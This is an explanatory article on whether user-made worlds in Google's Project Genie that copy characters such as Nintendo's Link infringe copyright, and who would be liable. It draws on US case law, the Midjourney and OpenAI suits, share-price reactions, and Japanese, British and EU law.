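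Google may want a licence to avoid a lawsuit, or to offer official characters that its competitors can't, so an offer to pay for one isn't an admission that Google needed it. The reports don't mention game companies, so Link and Mario would remain unlicensed even if Google made a deal with all of these studios.

### Complaints about Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

Two video generators drew much louder complaints than Project Genie did. Sora 2 came out around the start of October 2025, and users quickly made clips of Mario, Pikachu and Darth Vader. *Hollywood-AI battle deepens, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights and consent* (Lee and Masunaga, 2025) describes an immediate backlash from film studios and talent agencies, who argued that OpenAI had to get explicit permission and pay.

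OpenAI had planned an opt-out system, under which users could generate a character unless its owner objected. After the complaints it changed to opt-in, which requires the owner to agree first and so also protects small companies that never complain. Phillips recalls in his article about Project Genie that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the clips "interactive fan fiction" and promised rights holders "more granular control".

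Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, caused a similar dispute in February 2026, about two weeks after Project Genie opened. Users made and posted realistic clips of film stars and well-known characters. Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, also protested. ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of characters and people's likenesses, but gave few details.

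Google never announced a comparable change for Project Genie, though it seems to have quietly blocked Mario. It was probably under less pressure because far fewer people could use Project Genie than Sora 2, which was free, though at first by invitation. The film studios also had less to object to, since nearly all the known Genie clips imitated games.

### Why game company shares fell

Shares in several game companies fell sharply on Friday, 30 January, the day after the launch. That afternoon, Reuters reported falls of 10% for Take-Two, over 12% for Roblox and 21% for Unity (Kachwala, 2026, *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*). Take-Two recovered a little before the market closed, but the other two fell further, according to The Verge's *Video game company stock prices dip*.

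| Company | Main business | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | Game engine | 24.2% at Friday's close |
| Roblox | Platform for games made by users | 13.2% at Friday's close |
| Take-Two | Games, including *Grand Theft Auto* | 7.9% at Friday's close |
| Nintendo | Games and consoles | About 8.7%, then a partial recovery |
| Capcom | Games | 7.4% on Monday |

The Nintendo figure comes from Nintendo Life, which doesn't give exact dates for it. The Capcom figure comes from PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*, which notes that Capcom had just published its financial results, so Genie may not have been the only cause. Shares in EA and Ubisoft seemed unaffected. EA's shares probably held steady because it had already agreed to a buyout at a fixed price per share.

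Some reports exaggerated the fall in Unity's share price. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie* puts it at 35%, but the prices in the same article, from $38.40 to a low of $27.80, amount to a fall of about 28%.

Investors worried about competition. Kachwala explains that Project Genie could disrupt game development, which can take studios five to seven years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If anyone could type a description and get a good game, studios might need fewer game engines and players might buy fewer games.

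The pattern of share price falls supports this explanation. Unity, which sells tools for making games rather than games with famous characters, fell the most. Nintendo, whose characters dominated the coverage, fell much less. If investors had mainly feared that people would copy characters, Nintendo should have been among the worst affected. The falls are therefore not evidence that any company had made a copyright complaint.

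Analysts thought the market had overreacted. Dylan Becker of the investment bank William Blair called the concerns "overblown", and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI said investors were overlooking the importance of creativity and playing with others.

Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, presented world models as useful to his company. He said their output was too unpredictable for games that have to behave the same way each time, but that developers could bring it into Unity and add proper rules and physics. He had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders, but characters in the early Genie worlds did walk through walls, which supports his point about reliability.

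Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, was even more positive. In The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO*, he called Project Genie "an opportunity, not a problem" and "a great sign of things to come". He argued that creators use tools to make entertainment, and that the tools won't become entertainment by themselves.

Zelnick didn't mention copyright in the interview, even though people had been posting Genie worlds in the style of *Grand Theft Auto*. Those worlds may have been too generic for a complaint. He said Take-Two had hundreds of AI projects under way, and a company that relies so heavily on AI may not want to publicly dispute how Google trained a model.

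## Would such a world infringe copyright, and who would be liable?

Under US law, a subscriber who makes a recognisable version of Nintendo's character Link in Project Genie and posts the video has probably infringed Nintendo's copyright, unless she is parodying or commenting on the Zelda games. Whether she infringes is less certain if she never shares the world. Google could be liable too, most likely if a court decides that Google made the copy itself, because in March 2026 the Supreme Court sharply limited companies' liability for their customers' infringement. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have applied these rules to a world model, and nobody appears to have sued over Project Genie.

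### Does copyright protect Link, and how close must the copy be?

Federal courts in California, where Google has its headquarters, use a three-part test for characters from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the car was a character in its own right and that he had infringed DC's copyright. Under the test, a character must:

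- have physical as well as conceptual qualities
- have traits consistent enough that people recognise it wherever it appears, even if its exact look changes
- be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

Link should pass easily. Nintendo has drawn him both as a cartoon child and as a fairly realistic young man, but players still recognise him at once by his pointed ears, sword and shield. Mario and Shadow should pass too. A figure in a world that imitates *Grand Theft Auto* might not, if he is just an armed man in a fast car.

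Nintendo would also have to show that somebody copied Link and that the result is substantially similar to him. Copying is easy to show if the user uploaded a screenshot or typed his name. To judge similarity, courts in the Ninth Circuit first set aside whatever copyright doesn't cover, such as stock fantasy elements, and compare what is left. A jury then decides whether an ordinary person would find the two works similar overall. Many fantasy heroes have pointed ears and a tunic, so a blurry swordsman seen only from behind might not be similar enough, but a frame that clearly shows Link's face, clothes and shield almost certainly would be.

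The paraglider is good evidence about training but much less useful in court, because copyright doesn't cover the rules of a game. Anyone can make a game in which the hero jumps off a cliff and glides. In *Tetris Holding v. Xio Interactive* (2012), a federal court in New Jersey accepted that other developers could use the rules of *Tetris*, but found that Xio had infringed by copying the look of the *Tetris* pieces and board. Nintendo would have to rely on how Link, his glider and Hyrule look.

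Copyright infringement doesn't require intent. A user who asks for an original plumber, gets Mario and posts the result could still be liable, though a court can reduce the damages if the infringement was innocent.

### From the uploaded screenshot to the posted video

When the subscriber turns a *Breath of the Wild* screenshot into a world and posts the video, every step involves at least one of the five rights that the Copyright Act gives an owner. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) lists these as the rights to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works, distribute copies to the public, perform the work publicly and display it publicly.

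| Step | Who makes the copy | Right involved | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded image | The user, on Google's servers | Reproduction | Fair use, perhaps implied permission |
| World sketch | The user or Google | Reproduction, derivative works | Fair use |
| Streamed world | The user or Google, if it counts as a copy | Derivative works, perhaps reproduction and public performance | Too brief to be a copy, fair use |
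| Downloaded video | The user, with Google's help | Reproduction | Private fair use |
| Public post | The user, on the host's servers | Reproduction, public performance | Fair use, and the safe harbour for the host |

Uploading is the simplest step legally. Nintendo's Switch has a screenshot button and lets players share the images, so the user might argue that Nintendo allowed the upload. But permission to share a picture with friends doesn't clearly include permission to have an AI model redraw it.

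The world sketch is a saved picture, so it counts as a copy. It is also a new picture based on Nintendo's, which could make it a derivative work.

It is harder to say whether the streamed world counts as a copy. Under the Copyright Act, a copy has to last for "more than transitory duration". In a 2008 case about a remote video recorder run by the cable company Cablevision, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that data kept in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds didn't last long enough. Project Genie shows each frame for about 0.04 seconds. But the model needs some memory of earlier frames to keep the world consistent, and the app can provide a video of the visit afterwards, so Google must store either the frames or something that can recreate them. A court would want to know what Google keeps and for how long.

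Nintendo could also argue that Google publicly performs Nintendo's work by streaming Link to subscribers. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court found a public performance even though Aereo sent each subscriber a separate stream. But Aereo's subscribers were watching the same television programmes, while each Genie world is different. *Aereo* therefore helps Nintendo only if the court treats Link, rather than the particular world, as the work Google is performing.

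The download gives the user a lasting copy, so the argument about duration no longer helps her. Her best defence is that she keeps the video at home. In 1984, in a case about Sony's Betamax recorder, the Supreme Court held that viewers could record television programmes to watch later. Her case differs because Betamax owners were recording programmes they could already watch for free, and Nintendo doesn't offer Link's adventures that way.

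By posting the video, she shows Link to the public and loses the argument about private use.

### Duke Nukem levels and the Game Genie

Two older Ninth Circuit decisions are relevant to the streamed world. One involved the Game Genie, a device with no connection to Google that the toy company Galoob sold in the early 1990s. It fitted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console, and let players enter codes that changed up to three features of a game, for example to get extra lives. The changes disappeared when players switched the console off, and the data on the cartridge stayed the same.

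In *Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo* (1992), the court held that play altered by the Game Genie, a device that changed how Nintendo games ran, wasn't a derivative work because it didn't incorporate Nintendo's game in any concrete or permanent form. The court added that even if the altered play were a derivative work, players who altered their own games at home were making fair use of them.

*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) had the opposite result. FormGen's shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D* came with a tool for building new levels, and players shared their levels online. Micro Star downloaded 300 of them and sold them on a CD. The level files contained none of FormGen's artwork, only instructions for where the game should place its own pictures. The court still held that the files infringed, because they described new adventures for Duke in exact and permanent detail, and only FormGen had the right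 to make sequels.

A streamed Link world is less permanent than Micro Star's files. Saving the prompt doesn't change that, because the same prompt can produce a different world next time, whereas a *Duke Nukem* file always produced the same level. In this respect Project Genie is closer to Galoob's device. But Galoob's customers owned Nintendo's cartridges, which supplied nearly everything on the screen. A Genie user may never have paid Nintendo anything, yet gets a new adventure for Link.

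*Micro Star* therefore looks like the closer precedent overall, especially once she downloads the video. *Galoob* would help most if she explored a world once and didn't save it.

### Would fair use excuse the user?

Fair use allows some copying without permission. US courts decide it case by case, using four factors.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court gave a lot of weight to whether the new use has the same purpose as the original. Walking Link around Hyrule for fun is much of the reason people buy *Breath of the Wild*, so a world made for that has much the same purpose. The user would have a better case if she made Link queue at a passport office to mock the errands in his games, because a parody has to borrow from its target. It also helps that she isn't selling anything, though that helps less if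 her channel carries adverts.

The second factor, the nature of the original work, favours Nintendo because Link is creative rather than factual, but this factor seldom decides a case.

The third factor is how much she took. She used no story or music from the game, and her video lasts only a minute. But if Link is a work in his own right, she took nearly all of his appearance.

Courts haven't created a general exception for fan works, though fans often assume that a free and affectionate tribute is safe. In January 2017 a federal judge in California held that the makers of *Axanar*, a crowdfunded *Star Trek* film, couldn't rely on fair use. The two sides settled soon afterwards. The makers had raised more than $1 million, so the case involved a much bigger project than a one-minute clip. Most small fan works never reach a court because the copyright owner doesn't bother to sue, but that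 doesn't mean the owner has given permission.

### Could a one-minute world compete with a Nintendo game?

The fourth factor is harm to the market for the original and for works based on it. Pete Lewin, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, raised this point with GamesIndustry.biz just after the launch. He thought Project Genie posed the same legal questions as AI image tools, but he distinguished memes of a character from entire game worlds, which "could one day begin cannibalising [rights holders'] own official products".

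In January 2026 that day was a long way off. A player might spend 50 hours on *Breath of the Wild*. Doing the same in Project Genie would take 3,000 one-minute visits, none of which would continue the story from the last. Google says it didn't build the tool for making games, according to Wccftech's *Google says Project Genie not built for making video games* (2026).

Lewin was talking about the future, though, and the upgraded Genie 3 already allows three-minute visits. Longer visits alone still wouldn't be enough, because even an hour in a world where Link can't finish a quest is a poor replacement for the game.

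Nintendo's better argument is that it could lose licence fees. Courts count lost licence fees as well as lost sales, and they consider what would happen if many people did the same thing. Disney's short-lived deal with OpenAI and the reported price of about $40 million for a character suggest that companies will pay for this kind of use, or at least negotiate over it. If Google can offer Link without paying, Nintendo will find it harder to license him to anyone else.

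This argument is partly circular, because Google owes a fee only if it needs a licence. Courts therefore tend to count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The market for AI versions of famous characters probably qualifies by now. It wouldn't matter much that Nintendo has no such product, since the court in *Micro Star* left it to FormGen to decide whether to enter the market for new Duke stories.

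### Was Kotaku right that the worlds are illegal?

Kotaku said Jay Peters's Nintendo worlds aren't legal. Its only stated reason was the message about third-party content providers that stopped him from making more *Super Mario 64* worlds. That message is weak evidence of infringement, because a company may refuse a lawful request out of caution, to avoid an argument with Nintendo, or because its filter is crude.

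Kotaku is probably right about most people who post a straightforward imitation of a Nintendo game. But Peters has one of the better defences, because he made his worlds to test a new product and published short clips in an article that criticised them. The Copyright Act lists news reporting and criticism among its examples of fair use. A subscriber who posted the same clips just to show them off would have a much weaker case.

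### Did Google make the copy itself?

Direct liability falls on whoever makes the copy. As Ochoa notes, direct liability doesn't require knowledge or intent, so Google couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know a world contained Link.

Most US courts require some deliberate act by the defendant, beyond owning the machine. In the Cablevision case, the court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though Cablevision owned the equipment. Google could argue that its subscriber is in the same position, because she asked for Link and the app followed her prompt.

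The comparison with a video recorder works fairly well for a user who uploads a screenshot, since she supplies Link's appearance, but less well for one who only types his name. A video recorder contains no films until somebody records one, whereas Google's models can draw Link because of how Google trained them, and they fill in every detail the user leaves out. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* also contrasts AI services with the private copying of the Betamax era, because the services can distribute works globally and may charge for them.

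Even if the user has a good fair use defence, Google may not be able to rely on it. In 1996 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled against a copy shop that had photocopied extracts from books for university students. The students wanted the extracts for their courses, but the shop was copying for profit. Google likewise offers Project Genie as part of a paid subscription, even if a user makes a world only for fun.

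Courts haven't settled who makes an AI model's output. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, accepted that claims over infringing output in the litigation against OpenAI can survive an early motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs still have to prove those claims.

### Google's liability for its users after *Cox v. Sony*

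If the user makes the copy, Nintendo would need to rely on secondary liability to hold Google responsible. Secondary liability requires the user to have infringed, so Google wouldn't be secondarily liable for a private world that counts as fair use.

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. The companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox wasn't contributorily liable (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

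Writing for seven justices, Justice Clarence Thomas held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that knowing some customers infringe isn't enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or that its service is "tailored to" infringement.

Google looks fairly safe under this rule. Project Genie isn't tailored to infringement, because people can use it to make many lawful worlds, such as marshmallow castles. GamesIndustry.biz noted that Google told users in a video that they could "be any character". Nintendo would probably cite that line as evidence of inducement, but it is too vague to prove much.

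In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the leading case on inducement, the file-sharing companies tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music. They also made no attempt to filter out infringing files, which the Supreme Court treated as further evidence of intent. Google, by contrast, blocked Mario and some Disney characters.

Ochoa criticises the majority in *Cox* for overlooking the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, but a service provider can learn what a particular customer is doing and stop it. Google is better placed than Cox was to know what its users are doing, because it receives every prompt. But under the majority's rule, even specific knowledge probably isn't enough to make Google liable unless it also encouraged the infringement.

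AI companies have already benefited from the decision. In June, the New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). But a similar claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA's AI toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained the plaintiffs' books. The nearest equivalent in Project Genie would be a built-in option to play as a copyrighted character such as Link, and there is no sign that Google offered one.

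Nintendo could also claim vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court didn't address. It applies to a company that can control the infringement and has a direct financial interest in it, even if the company doesn't know about it. Google can control Project Genie, since it can refuse a prompt or close an account.

The financial interest is harder to prove. The appeals court in *Cox* found no direct benefit because customers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. Ultra subscribers also pay a flat fee, which covers other products besides Project Genie. Nintendo would need evidence that people subscribed to play with characters like Link.

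### Does the safe harbour cover what Google's model generates?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's "safe harbour" protects websites that act on takedown notices. A site doesn't have to search for infringements to keep this protection. Courts have also held that a site loses it only if it knew about specific infringing items, so knowing in general that people make Mario worlds wouldn't be enough.

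The rule covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". The uploaded screenshot fits that description, and the YouTube video probably does too, although Nintendo might object that the company hosting it also owns the model that made it.

The generated world is a much worse fit. Nintendo would complain that Google's model drew Link, which happens before anyone stores the result. Google could reply that courts have interpreted the phrase broadly enough to cover automatic steps such as converting an uploaded video to another format. But a converted video still shows what the user uploaded, whereas Project Genie produces new pictures. A world in the public gallery is somewhere in between, because the user chose to share it but Google's model generated its contents.

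Courts do not seem to have ruled on the point. Google still has good reason to process takedown notices. Ochoa expects hosting companies to keep doing so after *Cox*, because the safe harbour also protects them from direct and vicarious liability, for which lack of intent is no defence.

### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney

The closest case to a dispute over Project Genie is the film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney in California. Midjourney also sells subscriptions to a tool that draws famous characters on request. The studios argue that Midjourney copied their characters in training and distributed copies to subscribers in images and videos, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

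Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that Midjourney argues that its use is fair and that any infringement is by its users. Midjourney also says that its model learns much as a person learns to draw. If the court rejects the argument about users, Google will find it harder to make the same argument about Genie.

In November 2025, Judge John Kronstadt approved an agreement to combine Warner Bros.' case against Midjourney with Disney and Universal's. PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* lists David Singer, who wrote Disney's letter to Google, among the lawyers for Warner Bros.

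In mid-October 2026 the studios and Midjourney were still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes a court order of 29 September under which Midjourney must hand over all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The data goes into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts, and a named person has to swear that Midjourney left nothing out. A lawsuit over Genie could produce similar evidence about its training data, though the public probably wouldn't see it.

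Midjourney has had less success getting evidence from the studios. In June the court refused to make them disclose prompts that hadn't generated any material in their complaint. Those prompts might have shown how hard it was to get a recognisable character. The court also denied a request for information about the studios' own use of AI, and Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*).

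In July, Midjourney asked Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios replied that the motion ignored their vicarious claim and that they had alleged plenty of facts showing an intent to encourage infringement. PayAuthors reported on 17 October that the motion was still pending, and there seems to have been no decision by early December.

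There were 139 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by 31 August, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). A small claim involving Genie could be easy to miss among so many, but a suit by Nintendo or Sega would have been major news.

### Was it lawful to train on the characters?

Training raises a separate question. Google could have infringed by copying game footage for training even if Genie never drew Link for anyone, and Genie could produce an infringing Link even if the training was lawful. Google hasn't said whether it used such footage, so Nintendo would first have to prove that it did. The main rulings so far concern text:

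| Case | Ruling on training | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal in September |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Fair use for purchased books, but not for a library of pirated ones | Settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Fair use on the evidence in that case | Other claims continuing |

The Ross decision is the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

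*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The ruling threatens Genie less than Madigan's title suggests, because Ross's tool found existing court decisions and competed directly with Westlaw, while Genie generates new scenes and competes very weakly with a Nintendo game.

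The other two rulings, both from June 2025, are only slightly more favourable to Google. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads *Kadrey* as suggesting that training a language model usually isn't fair use, and says Meta won because of "poor lawyering" by the other side. In *Bartz*, the authors didn't allege that Anthropic's model gave its users infringing copies of their books, whereas Nintendo could cite clips of Link as evidence of infringing output.

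Cleary Gottlieb's *The open questions in US generative AI copyright litigation* (2026) identified the central question as whether models help people create something new or substitute for the works they learned from. Google could point to a marshmallow castle as something new, while Nintendo could point to a copy of Hyrule as a substitute. A court might find the training lawful and still hold that particular worlds infringe.

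Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a California judge let YouTube creators continue a lawsuit against ByteDance for allegedly scraping millions of their videos to train AI. Part of the case concerns bypassing YouTube's technical protections. Google owns YouTube and wouldn't have needed to bypass them, so Nintendo would have to rely on the copying itself.

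### Japan, Britain and the European Union

Project Genie is now available outside the United States too, and other countries' laws could lead to different results.

Japan is more permissive about training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows companies to copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. But Japan has no general fair use defence, so a user who posts a recognisable Link would need a specific exception, and the one for private copying wouldn't cover a public post.

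Britain has no general fair use defence either, though it has narrower exceptions for purposes such as parody and pastiche. Loughborough University's *Ready Player One?* places fan works and game modifications in a grey area where they may infringe copyright. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that an image model wasn't itself an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place abroad, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company may train such a model in Britain.

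The European Union allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. It also has exceptions for parody and pastiche, which may protect some fan videos. But in November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised, and that OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, was responsible for the output. This was a first-instance ruling about text, but a court that applied the same reasoning to Genie would probably hold Google responsible if a user typed "Link" and its models generated Nintendo's character.
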